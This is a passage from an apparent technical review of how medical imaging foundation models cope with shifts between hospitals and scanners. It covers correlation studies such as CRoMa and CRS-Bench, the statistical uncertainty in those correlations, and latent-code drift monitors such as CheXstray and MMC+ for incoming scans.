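PLISM separates the effects of the scanner from those of the stain, but all its tissue was processed at one institution, so it doesn't capture differences between hospitals' patients or disagreements between their pathologists. When hospitals label borderline lesions differently, recognising the hospital helps a model predict the recorded diagnosis. Removing information about the hospital from the representation would then lower measured accuracy without making the model any worse at recognising disease.

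Some studies vary a single factor. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate stain changes towards measured targets to attribute a change in performance to a known property of the stain. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tests changes in slide appearance separately from changes in how common each cancer grade is.

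A hospital could also separate the causes step by step with its own slides. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at the hospital that developed it and 78% accurate at a new one. Staff rescan the new hospital's slides on the original hospital's scanner, and accuracy rises to 86%, so the scanner accounts for 8 of the 12 lost points. Pathologists from the original hospital then relabel the slides, and accuracy rises to 88%, so labeling accounts for 2 more. Staining, tissue preparation and patients account for the remaining 2. The split is approximate because the causes can interact. For example, a scanner with poor contrast may reduce accuracy more on pale slides, so changing the order of the steps could change each cause's share.

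Radiologists can't rescan an old X-ray or MRI in this way, because they would have to image the patient again. Volunteers do travel between hospitals for repeated scans, but they are usually few and healthy.

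## Correlation studies: whether sensitivity predicts reliability under shift

A correlation study scores each encoder on a property of its representation and on its performance under a shift, then checks whether the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two studies from the summer of 2026 did this, one with 20 pathology encoders and the other with 15 encoders for skin, eye and chest images. The pathology study measured how strongly hospitals shape the representation, and the other used a composite of several properties. Both give only indirect evidence because neither made the most obvious comparison, between how far a representation moves when only the image degrades and how much accuracy drops at a new hospital.

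### A margin between biology and hospital

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, introduces the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each patch of tissue, the software finds the five most similar patches that have the same diagnosis but come from other hospitals. It also finds the five most similar patches that come from the same hospital but have a different diagnosis. It then averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to each group and computes

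```
CRoMa = ( d_hospital − d_biology ) / ( d_hospital + d_biology )
```

Here d_biology is a patch's average distance to the patches that share only its diagnosis, and d_hospital is its average distance to those that share only its hospital. If d_hospital is 0.30 and d_biology is 0.20, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2. A positive margin means the patch is closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from its own hospital. Doubling every distance leaves the margin unchanged, so encoders with different distance scales can be compared. An encoder's overall score is the median margin over all patches. CRoMa gives every patch a score, whereas the Robustness Index could use only 10 to 46% of the Camelyon patches, depending on the encoder.

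On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median, but every encoder had some patches with negative margins. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, yet 12.9% of patches had a zero or negative margin with Virchow2, compared with 22.5% with CONCH. The encoders ranked similarly on the three datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between datasets.

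To find out whether the margin predicts errors, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on sets of patches in which diagnosis and hospital were increasingly correlated. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the hospital fully determines the diagnosis. The number of patches and the share of each diagnosis stayed the same. At each level they computed

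```
loss = ( a(0) − a(V) ) / ( a(0) − chance )
```

where a(V) is the probe's balanced accuracy on test images in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated. A fall from 0.95 to 0.792 on a two-way task is a loss of 35%, because chance is 0.5. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a loss of 100%. Averaging the loss over all values of V gives one score for how easily the encoder leads a probe into using the hospital as a shortcut.

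Encoders with larger margins lost less accuracy. When the test images came from hospitals in the training data, the rank correlation between margin and resistance to shortcuts was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on both the TCGA and the oesophageal patches. On images from unseen hospitals, it fell to 0.64 on Camelyon, 0.85 on TCGA and 0.77 on the oesophageal patches. Grisi and colleagues expected this drop, because accuracy at an unseen hospital also depends on how well the probe transfers to new images in general. Another reason may be that, for Camelyon and TCGA, the margin was measured on the same patches used in the known-hospital tests.

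The margin is not much better at ranking encoders than simpler measures. The Robustness Index predicted resistance to shortcuts about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 at known hospitals and 0.65 to 0.84 at unseen ones. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital had a correlation of −0.94 with the margin, so ranking encoders from lowest to highest accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by margin. DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on everyday photographs that the team left out of the correlations, is an exception. It had the lowest hospital accuracy, but its margin was only 0.05, perhaps because it was also the worst at recognising tumours.

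Computing CRoMa also requires more information than measuring sensitivity to blur or noise. It needs patches from several hospitals, each labelled with its diagnosis and hospital. The margin can help a developer choose an encoder before training a diagnostic model, but a hospital cannot compute it from its own unlabelled scans.

The study also ran the test on four whole-slide encoders, using prostate biopsies. PRISM had the highest median margin (0.26), but MOOZY, whose median margin was slightly negative, lost the least accuracy from shortcuts (6.5%, compared with 7.8% for PRISM). The two encoders with strongly negative margins lost 18.9% and 24.5%. MOOZY's training data included the collection the biopsies came from, which may have helped it.

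### CRS-Bench and the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

Lin, Ren and colleagues compared 15 frozen encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays in *CRS-Bench* (August 2026). They trained the same kind of linear probe on each encoder and tested it on clean images and on images with blur, JPEG compression, reduced contrast, Rician noise or a cropped field of view, each at three severities. They also applied the probes trained on CheXpert (191,229 chest X-rays) to MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another institution, without retraining.

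Each encoder received four scores: AUROC, calibration, the share of its AUROC that it kept when the probe had few labelled images, and robustness. For chest X-rays, robustness is

```
robustness = 1 − ( mean drop + worst drop + drop on MIMIC-CXR ) / 3
```

Each drop is a fraction of the clean AUROC, and the first two terms cover the synthetic degradations. If the AUROC falls by 2% on average, by 8% under the worst degradation and by 20% on MIMIC-CXR, robustness is 0.90. The Clinical Reliability Score (CRS) combines the four scores. The share of other encoders that an encoder matches or beats on all four scores has 60% of the weight. The other 40% depends on how close the encoder's profile is to the best possible one and on its weakest score.

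Lin and colleagues removed the MIMIC-CXR results from the CRS and checked how well the remaining score predicted AUROC on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.529, compared with 0.864 for clean AUROC on CheXpert. A developer who wants the highest AUROC at MIMIC-CXR's institution would therefore do better to choose a model by its clean AUROC at CheXpert's.

This comparison is not a fair test of sensitivity. Robustness is only one of four components in the CRS, and the score also includes results on skin and retinal images, which have little to do with chest X-rays. The target also favours AUROC, because it is the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rather than the drop in AUROC. An encoder that falls from 0.82 to 0.74 loses more than one that falls from 0.72 to 0.70, but still ranks higher. A more direct test would correlate the drop under synthetic degradation with the drop on MIMIC-CXR.

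Even the rank correlation of 0.864 may be of little help in choosing between good encoders. On CheXpert, six encoders scored between 0.782 and 0.816, and the other nine between 0.686 and 0.733. If the same six were also the best on MIMIC-CXR but the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average 0.72. At least three of the six (BioViL, CheXzero and RAD-DINO) had MIMIC-CXR in their training data. This may also have contributed to the gap on MIMIC-CXR between medical encoders, which had an average AUROC of 0.717, and general ones, which averaged 0.540. LLaVA-Med scored only 0.504 despite its medical training.

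Fine-tuning the encoders with low-rank adaptation also changed the CRS ranking, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.707 with the old one. The top three stayed in the top three, but BiomedCLIP dropped from 4th place to 13th and LLaVA-Med rose from 11th to 4th. A score measured on a frozen encoder may not apply after fine-tuning.

### Losing accuracy and losing calibration

Reliability under shift includes calibration, which can deteriorate separately from discrimination. Lin and colleagues compared the drop in AUROC under synthetic degradation with the rise in calibration error across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset. The correlation was 0.63, so each accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other.

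On skin photographs, MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the diagnoses well when the images were corrupted, but their calibration errors rose by 11.3 and 9.4 percentage points. On retinal photographs, LLaVA-Med's calibration error rose by 12.8 points on average and 41.8 points in the worst case. On chest X-rays, no encoder's error rose by more than 3.8 points. A study that tests only whether sensitivity predicts AUROC would miss these calibration failures, which matter when doctors act on a predicted probability.

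### Movement and accuracy measured together

A few studies have measured how far representations move and how accuracy changes in the same models. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between the shift in a network's features and its accuracy on tissue patches. The paper also notes that accuracy can differ for the same shift, because it depends on the network's last layer.

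*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four frozen chest X-ray encoders trained by joint-embedding prediction. Under strong noise, I-JEPA, which was trained on everyday photographs, had both the largest change in its representations and the largest drop in AUROC. The cosine similarity between its clean and noisy representations was 0.33, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54, while the AUROC of the other three changed by at most 0.01. On much brighter versions of the X-rays, however, I-JEPA lost the least AUROC (0.02) and RadJEPA the most (0.10). A hospital that chose among these encoders by their response to noise would have rejected the one least affected by overexposure.

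The mismatch between how far the representation moved and how much accuracy fell was clearer for brightness and contrast. Similarity was often lowest at the first of four settings, falling to 0.39 for CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, while AUROC kept falling until the last. Mansur and colleagues describe the first setting as the mildest, but it cut brightness to 30% or contrast to 20% of the original, whereas the last setting more than doubled them. The results therefore suggest that reducing brightness or contrast can move the representation further while increasing them lowers AUROC more, but they do not show that a mild change moved it more than a strong one. The clean AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.65 on 1,000 test images, so small differences between encoders could be due to chance.

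In the brain MRI experiments described earlier, too, the artefacts that lowered CKA most were not always those that disrupted segmentation most.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Degradation tests rely on the assumption that models which handle artificial blur or noise will also handle real differences between images. Researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly outside medicine, where many more trained models are available.

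In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested networks trained on photographs taken in ordinary weather on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. Average performance on the synthetic images had a Pearson correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real ones. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models.

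The match was much worse for some conditions. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog (0.349), as were brightness changes for night scenes (0.270). Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.680). A corruption's resemblance to the real condition is evidently not a reliable guide to how well it predicts performance.

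An older and larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), reached the opposite conclusion. It tested 204 models in 213 conditions. The models classified everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, and one of the real shifts was ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set. Robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm chooses to cause errors.

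Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the two studies correlated. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on clean images, and each loses 10 points on synthetic corruptions and 15 on real ones. Their scores are then 50, 60 and 70 on the synthetic images and 45, 55 and 65 on the real ones. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although the models are equally robust. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and their networks ranged from a 2015 design to recent ones, so differences in clean accuracy could have produced much of the 0.759.

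Taori and colleagues removed this effect by defining

```
effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from clean accuracy
```

Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models to fit the accuracy expected under shift from clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, so clean accuracy alone nearly determined those models' accuracy on the new images. The 0.864 in CRS-Bench resembles this pattern. Taori and colleagues also compare a model that drops from 80% to 75% with one that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first loses much less accuracy.

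Some single corruptions, including blur and changes in brightness, predicted effective robustness better than the average over all corruptions. But training on blurred or brightened images did not make models substantially more robust to the new datasets, which suggests that the link was not causal. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others, and proposed a method for choosing them. None of the medical studies discussed so far offers a comparable selection for moves between hospitals.

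*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) found more encouraging results. It measured how consistent and confident a model's predictions remain when its input changes, and found that this correlates strongly with accuracy, both across models and across test sets for a single model. But its invariance score is based on predictions, which can stay the same even when the representation changes. The study also compares invariance with accuracy itself, so some of the result could come from models that are better on clean images.

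### How precise are correlations over 15 or 20 encoders?

With so few encoders, chance can shift a correlation considerably. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting ρ to a scale on which errors are roughly bell-shaped, adding and subtracting a margin, and converting back:

```
z = ½ · log( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )        margin = 1.96 · √( (1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3) )
```

For ρ = 0.64 and n = 20 encoders, z is 0.76 and the margin is 0.52. The interval for z runs from 0.24 to 1.28, which corresponds to correlations from 0.23 to 0.86. The same calculation for the other results gives:

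| Comparison | Encoders | ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoMa and shortcut resistance, known hospitals, Camelyon | 20 | 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| The same, TCGA and oesophageal patches | 20 | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| CRoMa and shortcut resistance, unseen hospitals, Camelyon | 20 | 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.86 |
| The same, TCGA | 20 | 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| The same, oesophageal patches | 20 | 0.77 | 0.45 to 0.92 |
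| CRS without MIMIC-CXR and AUROC on MIMIC-CXR | 15 | 0.529 | −0.02 to 0.83 |
| CheXpert AUROC and AUROC on MIMIC-CXR | 15 | 0.864 | 0.57 to 0.96 |

The last two intervals overlap, so the advantage of plain AUROC over the CRS is uncertain. Both correlations use the same encoders and target, so a proper test would resample the encoders and recompute the difference between them each time.

The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula treats encoders as independent and many of the pathology encoders are related. The 20 include two versions each of Virchow, CONCH, Phikon and Hibou. H0-mini was trained using H-optimus-0, and mSTAR using UNI. Grouping related encoders leaves about 12 families. With n = 12, the interval for a correlation of 0.64 is 0.04 to 0.90.

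A high correlation can also lead to wrong choices. If both scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.93 means that the encoder with the larger margin is more resistant in about 89% of pairs. At 0.64, this falls to about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. Developers usually choose between a few of the best encoders, whose scores are close together, so they would be right less often than these percentages suggest.

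Clean accuracy may also inflate these correlations. The partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities x and y would be related if a third, c, stayed fixed:

```
r_xy·c = ( r_xy − r_xc · r_yc ) / √( (1 − r_xc²) · (1 − r_yc²) )
```

On Camelyon, CRoMa had a correlation of 0.56 with accuracy in recognising tumours. If this accuracy also had a correlation of 0.8 with resistance to shortcuts, controlling for it would lower the correlation between CRoMa and resistance to shortcuts from 0.64 to 0.39 for unseen hospitals, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for known hospitals. The 0.8 is an assumption, but the example shows that the correlation for known hospitals is much harder to attribute to accuracy. Other shared causes are possible. For instance, an encoder trained on slides from more hospitals may both reveal less about the hospital and recognise tumours better.

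### Ranking encoders and predicting one system's failure

Unlike a developer choosing an encoder, a hospital that already owns a diagnostic system needs to know whether that system will fail on the hospital's scans. Even a perfect correlation across encoders cannot show this, because the most robust of 20 encoders may still fail at a particular hospital.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied this problem with one frozen model, PathGen-CLIP. The study used three Camelyon hospitals as a reference and two others, with different scanners, as new sites. For each site, Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches and measured how far the representations had shifted from the reference. They then divided this shift by that of random batches from the reference hospitals, so a value of 1 means ordinary variation.

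| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of representations | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread in each direction | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | a fall of about 0.25 | a rise of 0.03 to 0.05 |

The hospital with the larger Mahalanobis shift had the better result. Mahalanobis distance has no sign, so it can be equally large whether a scanner makes tumours easier or harder to recognise. A large shift alone is therefore not proof of failure. The 40 batches come from only two hospitals, which is too few to estimate how often a large shift is harmless.

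Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that a network can do better on an unfamiliar scanner than on the one it was trained on. They scanned 44 skin tumours from dogs on five machines and trained networks to outline the tumours. A network trained only on images from the Aperio CS2 had a mean overlap score of 0.76 on that machine and between 0.78 and 0.84 on the other four.

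### Does reducing sensitivity improve reliability?

Changing an encoder's sensitivity in an experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across existing encoders. Wilm and colleagues trained their encoder to produce matching representations of the same tissue on three of the five scanners. This reduced the distance between representations from different scanners, including the two left out of the training. They then trained the network to outline tumours on CS2 images. Its score on the other four scanners was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than without the matching training, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs.

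The network's skip connections may explain part of this, because scanner differences could have bypassed the bottleneck where the team measured the distance. A classifier that takes only the representation as input has no skip connections around it, but SPECTRA's gains in AUROC on slide tasks were also small compared with its effect on the representation. Reducing sensitivity to scanners seems to help only modestly.

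Schoots and Cope (2023), in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, trained 51 small networks to encode photographs as strings of 64 to 512 bits and to pick the encoded photograph out of a group. They then altered the code directly by blanking out up to a quarter of the bits, choosing those that were almost always 0 or almost always 1. To allow for clean accuracy, they plotted their results in the same way as Taori and colleagues. On average, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points on handwritten digits but fell by 2.0 on images of colorectal tissue, where blanking out random bits raised it by 3.4. The results varied widely between networks, but they suggest that a change to the code that helps under one shift may not help under another.

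### A study that could decide the question

A decisive study would have to measure sensitivity without labels, measure reliability at real hospitals, and separate both from accuracy on clean images.

1. Train a large set of encoders that differ in data, method and random seed. If the observed correlation is 0.7, 20 independent encoders give an interval of 0.32 to 0.88, and 100 give 0.57 to 0.80. Released encoders are too few and too closely related, so most would have to be small ones trained for the purpose.
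2. Fix the degradations and the measure of movement before seeing any results from other hospitals. The natural measure is movement relative to the typical distance between patients.
3. Train the same linear probe on every encoder with labelled scans from one hospital, and record its AUROC and calibration error there.
4. Test the probes at ten or more hospitals whose scans none of the encoders has met in training. One panel of radiologists or pathologists should label all the test scans, so that differences in labelling practice do not count as failures.
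5. Check whether sensitivity predicts the loss of AUROC and the rise in calibration error among encoders with the same clean accuracy. The analysis should treat hospitals, not scans, as the independent units.

Pathology is the best place to start because laboratories can rescan the same slides. If sensitivity predicted performance losses when slides went through a new scanner, but not when the patients changed too, it would be useful to a hospital replacing its equipment but not to one buying a system developed elsewhere.

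The team could also use the same data to test whether sensitivity helps in choosing an encoder. Among encoders with nearly equal clean AUROC, they would pick the least sensitive one and compare its worst result at any hospital with that of an encoder picked at random from the same group. To test whether sensitivity causes the losses under shift, they could fine-tune copies of one encoder to different levels of sensitivity, discard any that got worse on clean scans, and see whether the less sensitive of the remaining copies lose less performance at the new hospitals.

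Predicting a single system's failures would require data from many more hospitals, because each hospital supplies only one data point. With ten hospitals, an observed correlation of 0.7 between the shift in a system's representations and its loss of accuracy would have a confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.93.

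## Latent codes as monitors of incoming scans

Because latent codes are sensitive to changes in scans, a hospital can use them to monitor a diagnostic system already in use. If the codes of incoming scans start to differ from those of the scans staff used to check the system, something about the scans or the patients has changed. This monitoring does not require diagnoses, so it can run every day. But it will miss harmful changes that do not affect the codes, and it will waste staff time if harmless changes trigger warnings.

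### Flagging a single scan

Methods for flagging a single scan compute a score for it and compare that score with those of reference scans from a period when the system was known to work. The simplest score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − dec(μ(x))‖². An autoencoder trained on ordinary scans should reconstruct other ordinary scans well and unusual ones badly. For a VAE, the training objective L(x) with β = 1 is also a lower bound on the scan's log-probability, so an unusually low value is another reason for suspicion.

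Other scores use only the code z. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the average reference code m, allowing for the normal spread in each direction:

```
D(z) = √( (z − m)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (z − m) )
```

Here S is the covariance matrix of the reference codes, which records how much each entry varies and how entries vary together. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary scans and another has 0.1. A difference of 0.5 is an unremarkable half a standard deviation in the first entry but five standard deviations in the second.

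A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to, say, the tenth-nearest reference code. It works better than the Mahalanobis distance when codes form clusters. If frontal and side-view X-rays form two separate clusters, their average lies in the empty space between them. An unusual scan whose code falls at that average has a Mahalanobis distance of zero but no close neighbours.

Staff can set the alarm level by scoring a separate set of ordinary scans and choosing the score that 5% of them exceed. A hospital that takes 400 scans a day would then get about 20 false alarms a day.

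### Why a blurred image can pass as normal

In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested several generative models on corrupted photographs of everyday subjects. For a VAE, the score combined the similarity between image and reconstruction with the KL term. Its AUROC for separating corrupted from clean images averaged 48.9% on CIFAR10 and 39.3% on ImageNet200. On CIFAR10, the AUROC barely rose with stronger corruption, from 48.3% at the mildest level to 49.5% at the strongest.

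An AUROC below 50% means that corrupted images tended to get more normal scores than clean ones. VAEs reconstruct broad structures better than fine detail, so they detect added noise fairly well but miss blur and colour changes. Suppose a VAE rebuilds everything in a scan except a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The reconstruction error is then just that pattern. A one-pixel blur leaves 29% of the pattern's amplitude, which cuts the squared error to about 8% of its original value, so the blurred scan gets a far more normal score than the sharp one.

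Likelihood has a similar weakness. In a normal distribution with 100 independent entries, the most probable single point is the centre, but almost all random draws lie at a distance of about 10 from it. An image at the centre would have a higher likelihood than any ordinary image and still be very unusual. One remedy also measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes around the image. In this example the slope is zero at the centre and about 10 for ordinary draws. Viviers and colleagues combine the two measures, counting a deviation in either direction as suspicious:

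```
score = | log p(x) − a₁ | / s₁  +  | slope − a₂ | / s₂
```

where a and s are the average and standard deviation of each measure over the training images. They applied this score to CovariateFlow, a model that computes exact likelihoods for fine detail without compressing the image. The average AUROC was 74.9% on CIFAR10 and 72.3% on ImageNet200, much better than the VAE but too low to judge single images reliably. The photographs were at most 64 pixels wide, and the experiments included no medical scans.

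### Flagging a stream of scans

Incoming scans can change as a group even when no single scan looks unusual. Suppose a new scanner shifts one entry of the latent code by 0.3 standard deviations. This is too small to stand out in any one scan, but the average over 400 scans has a standard error of only 0.05 standard deviations, so it lies six standard errors from its old value. A hospital needs to watch for both gradual drift and single anomalous inputs, which Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) call "soft" and "hard" failures in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of monitoring methods.

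To monitor a stream, the software compares two windows of codes:

1. It encodes the scans from a reference period in which staff measured the system's accuracy.
2. At regular intervals it encodes the most recent scans, for example those of the past 30 days.
3. It measures how far apart the two sets of codes are.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

For a single entry, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is a common choice. It takes every possible cut-off, compares the shares of old and new values below it, and reports the largest gap. For whole codes, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities within and between the windows:

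```
MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)
```

The function k measures the similarity of two codes and decreases as they move apart. MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical and, for suitable choices of k, only then. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the software pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

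That count yields a p-value, which depends on the number of scans as well as the size of the change. With 200 scans in each window, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level detects a change only if the gap between the two cumulative distributions reaches about 0.136, equivalent to a shift of a third of a standard deviation. With 2,500 scans in each, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is enough. A busy hospital that relies on p-values will therefore get alarms for trivial changes.

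A hospital can monitor for slow drift with a cumulative-sum chart, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists among earlier imaging monitors. The chart subtracts a small allowance from each deviation, adds up the remainders and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

### CheXstray

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first monitors of this kind for medical images. The team used PadChest, which contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and preserves the order in which they were taken. They pretrained a classifier for ten findings on CheXpert, then retrained its final layers on PadChest scans up to the end of 2012. Scans from 2013 served as the reference, and those from 2014 simulated a live stream. The team also trained a VAE from scratch on the PadChest training scans.

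For each day in 2014, the software compared the past 30 days with the reference on the VAE's codes, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the information stored with each scan, such as the patient's age, the view and the exposure settings. It used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for numbers and a chi-squared statistic, which compares observed with expected counts, for categories. Both depend on sample size, so the software computed them on 2,500 scans drawn at random from the window, with repeats allowed, and averaged the results over 20 such draws. Soin and colleagues ignored the p-values, which they found too noisy.

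The software then combined all the statistics into one number, the multi-modal concordance:

```
concordance = − Σ_i w_i · ( s_i − a_i ) / b_i
```

Here s_i is the current value of statistic i, and a_i and b_i are its average and standard deviation over windows in the reference year. The weight w_i measures how strongly that statistic correlates with the classifier's performance. Accuracy varied too little in ordinary windows for the team to estimate these weights, so they added scans that were difficult for the classifier.

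The 2014 stream showed no visible decline, and the team created three artificial ones:

- They added side-view X-rays, which the classifier had never met in training. Average AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and concordance to about −4. When they removed the frontal views altogether, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and concordance to about −8.
- They added three children's X-rays for every original one, with no stored information. Concordance fell sharply, but AUROC for pneumonia fell much less.
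- They replaced the stream with difficult scans. Concordance fell further as the scans became more difficult. Without the weights, the curves for different levels of difficulty almost coincided.

None of these experiments isolates the contribution of the codes. The stored view position alone would have identified the side-view X-rays, and the test with children's X-rays combined codes with predicted probabilities. For the difficult scans, the team chose diseased patients with low classifier scores and healthy ones with high scores, which directly changes the distribution of predicted probabilities. The team also derived the weights from scans chosen this way. The strong agreement between concordance and performance therefore partly results from the design.

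### A hospital stream during the pandemic

Two of the same researchers later helped test a successor, MMC+, on real changes. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) used all 90,581 chest X-ray studies made at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021, with the last three months of 2019 as the reference.

MMC+ replaces the VAE with MedImageInsight, a fixed, pretrained encoder. A VAE trained at one hospital fits a narrow range of images, and retraining it makes all earlier codes unusable for comparison. Differences between training runs of the same VAE make this problem worse. MMC+ also uses distances between distributions instead of test statistics, so its value does not grow just because a window contains more scans. Higher values mean greater change, and the team set the alarm level at 10 with a method that needs no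 examples of drift.

The value rose steeply in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic reached Massachusetts, and stayed high. Codes, predicted probabilities and stored information all changed together. If the drift is assumed to start with the state of emergency on 10 March, the monitor produced no false alarms and missed 27 of 479 drifted windows. It missed these because a 30-day window at first contains mostly older scans. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, the data contain only one major change, and by the study's dates only about 70 of the 234 pre-drift windows ended after the reference period.

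The table shows how often the classifier's AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

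When AUROC left its normal range, it fell for an enlarged heart but rose for lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues describe a high monitor value as a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance, so it can justify an audit but not a conclusion that the system has failed.

Stored information helped to explain the worst decline. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in this view, which makes enlargement harder to judge. Merkow and colleagues also showed that using a new reference period brings MMC+ back to its normal range. This stops the alarm but does not repair the classifier, whose AUROC for an enlarged heart stayed low throughout, so staff would have to audit and correct the system before changing the reference period.

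*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) also studied chest X-rays from the pandemic. Its monitor combined an autoencoder's codes with the classifier's outputs and detected the first wave after a delay, while the AUROC averaged over findings stayed fairly stable. An average can hide opposite changes in individual findings, like those in Massachusetts, but a hospital that cared only about average AUROC would have to count the alarm as false.

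### Checking heart outlines in radiotherapy

Doctors who plan radiotherapy for breast cancer need outlines of the heart's structures so that they can limit the dose there. Jin, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models*, built a monitor that predicts the accuracy of automatic outlines for each patient. They collected CT scans of 181 patients, some with contrast agent, metal implants, unusual anatomy or a face-down position, and added noise to others. The monitor computes four numbers:

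- the average cosine similarity between the scan's code and the codes of ordinary scans;
- the difference in brightness of the heart from that in ordinary scans;
- the noise level, estimated from how much a smoothing filter changes the scan;
- the overlap between the automatic outline and its reconstruction by a VAE trained only on correct outlines.

A linear model, fitted to 120 patients with hand-drawn outlines, predicted the Dice score from these numbers. On the remaining patients, its average error ranged from 0.036 to 0.046 across 19 segmentation networks. The monitor separated good outlines from poor ones, divided at a Dice score of 0.4, with an average accuracy of 97%.

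To measure the similarity of codes, Jin and colleagues compared a standard VAE, a VAE with a mixture of clusters as its reference distribution, a vector-quantised VAE, and a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean scans from noisy copies. The denoising autoencoder gave the lowest prediction error. However, the VAE's check of the outline's shape achieved an error of 0.045 without the other three numbers, compared with about 0.042 for the full monitor, so the codes of the scans can have contributed very little.

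Those codes also hardly responded to the most damaging change, the use of contrast agent, which makes the heart brighter and lowered the Dice scores of the 18 convolutional networks by 0.19 to 0.47. The team had to add heart brightness as a separate measure. Across ordinary and contrast scans, brightness had a correlation of −0.946 with the Dice score of one convolutional network, but only −0.191 with that of a transformer network, whose average score fell by just 0.03 with contrast agent. A monitor that examines only the scans therefore cannot detect whether a change will harm a particular network.

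Jin and colleagues tested the linear model on patients with the same kinds of abnormality as the patients used to fit it, so its errors could be larger on an unfamiliar abnormality. They also cropped every scan using the hand-drawn outlines, which a clinic would not have.

### Changes that do no harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the representations of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing the classifiers' outputs. Each classifier computes its outputs as W·h + b, where h is a representation of 1,024 numbers and W is a table of weights. The team took the direction in which representations vary most, removed every component that could affect any of the 18 outputs, and added the remainder to the representations at three strengths. A monitor using MMD on the representations raised an alarm in all six cases, while one using MMD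 on the outputs raised none. The results show that a statistically correct alarm can be unrelated to diagnosis, although the altered representations do not come from real scans.

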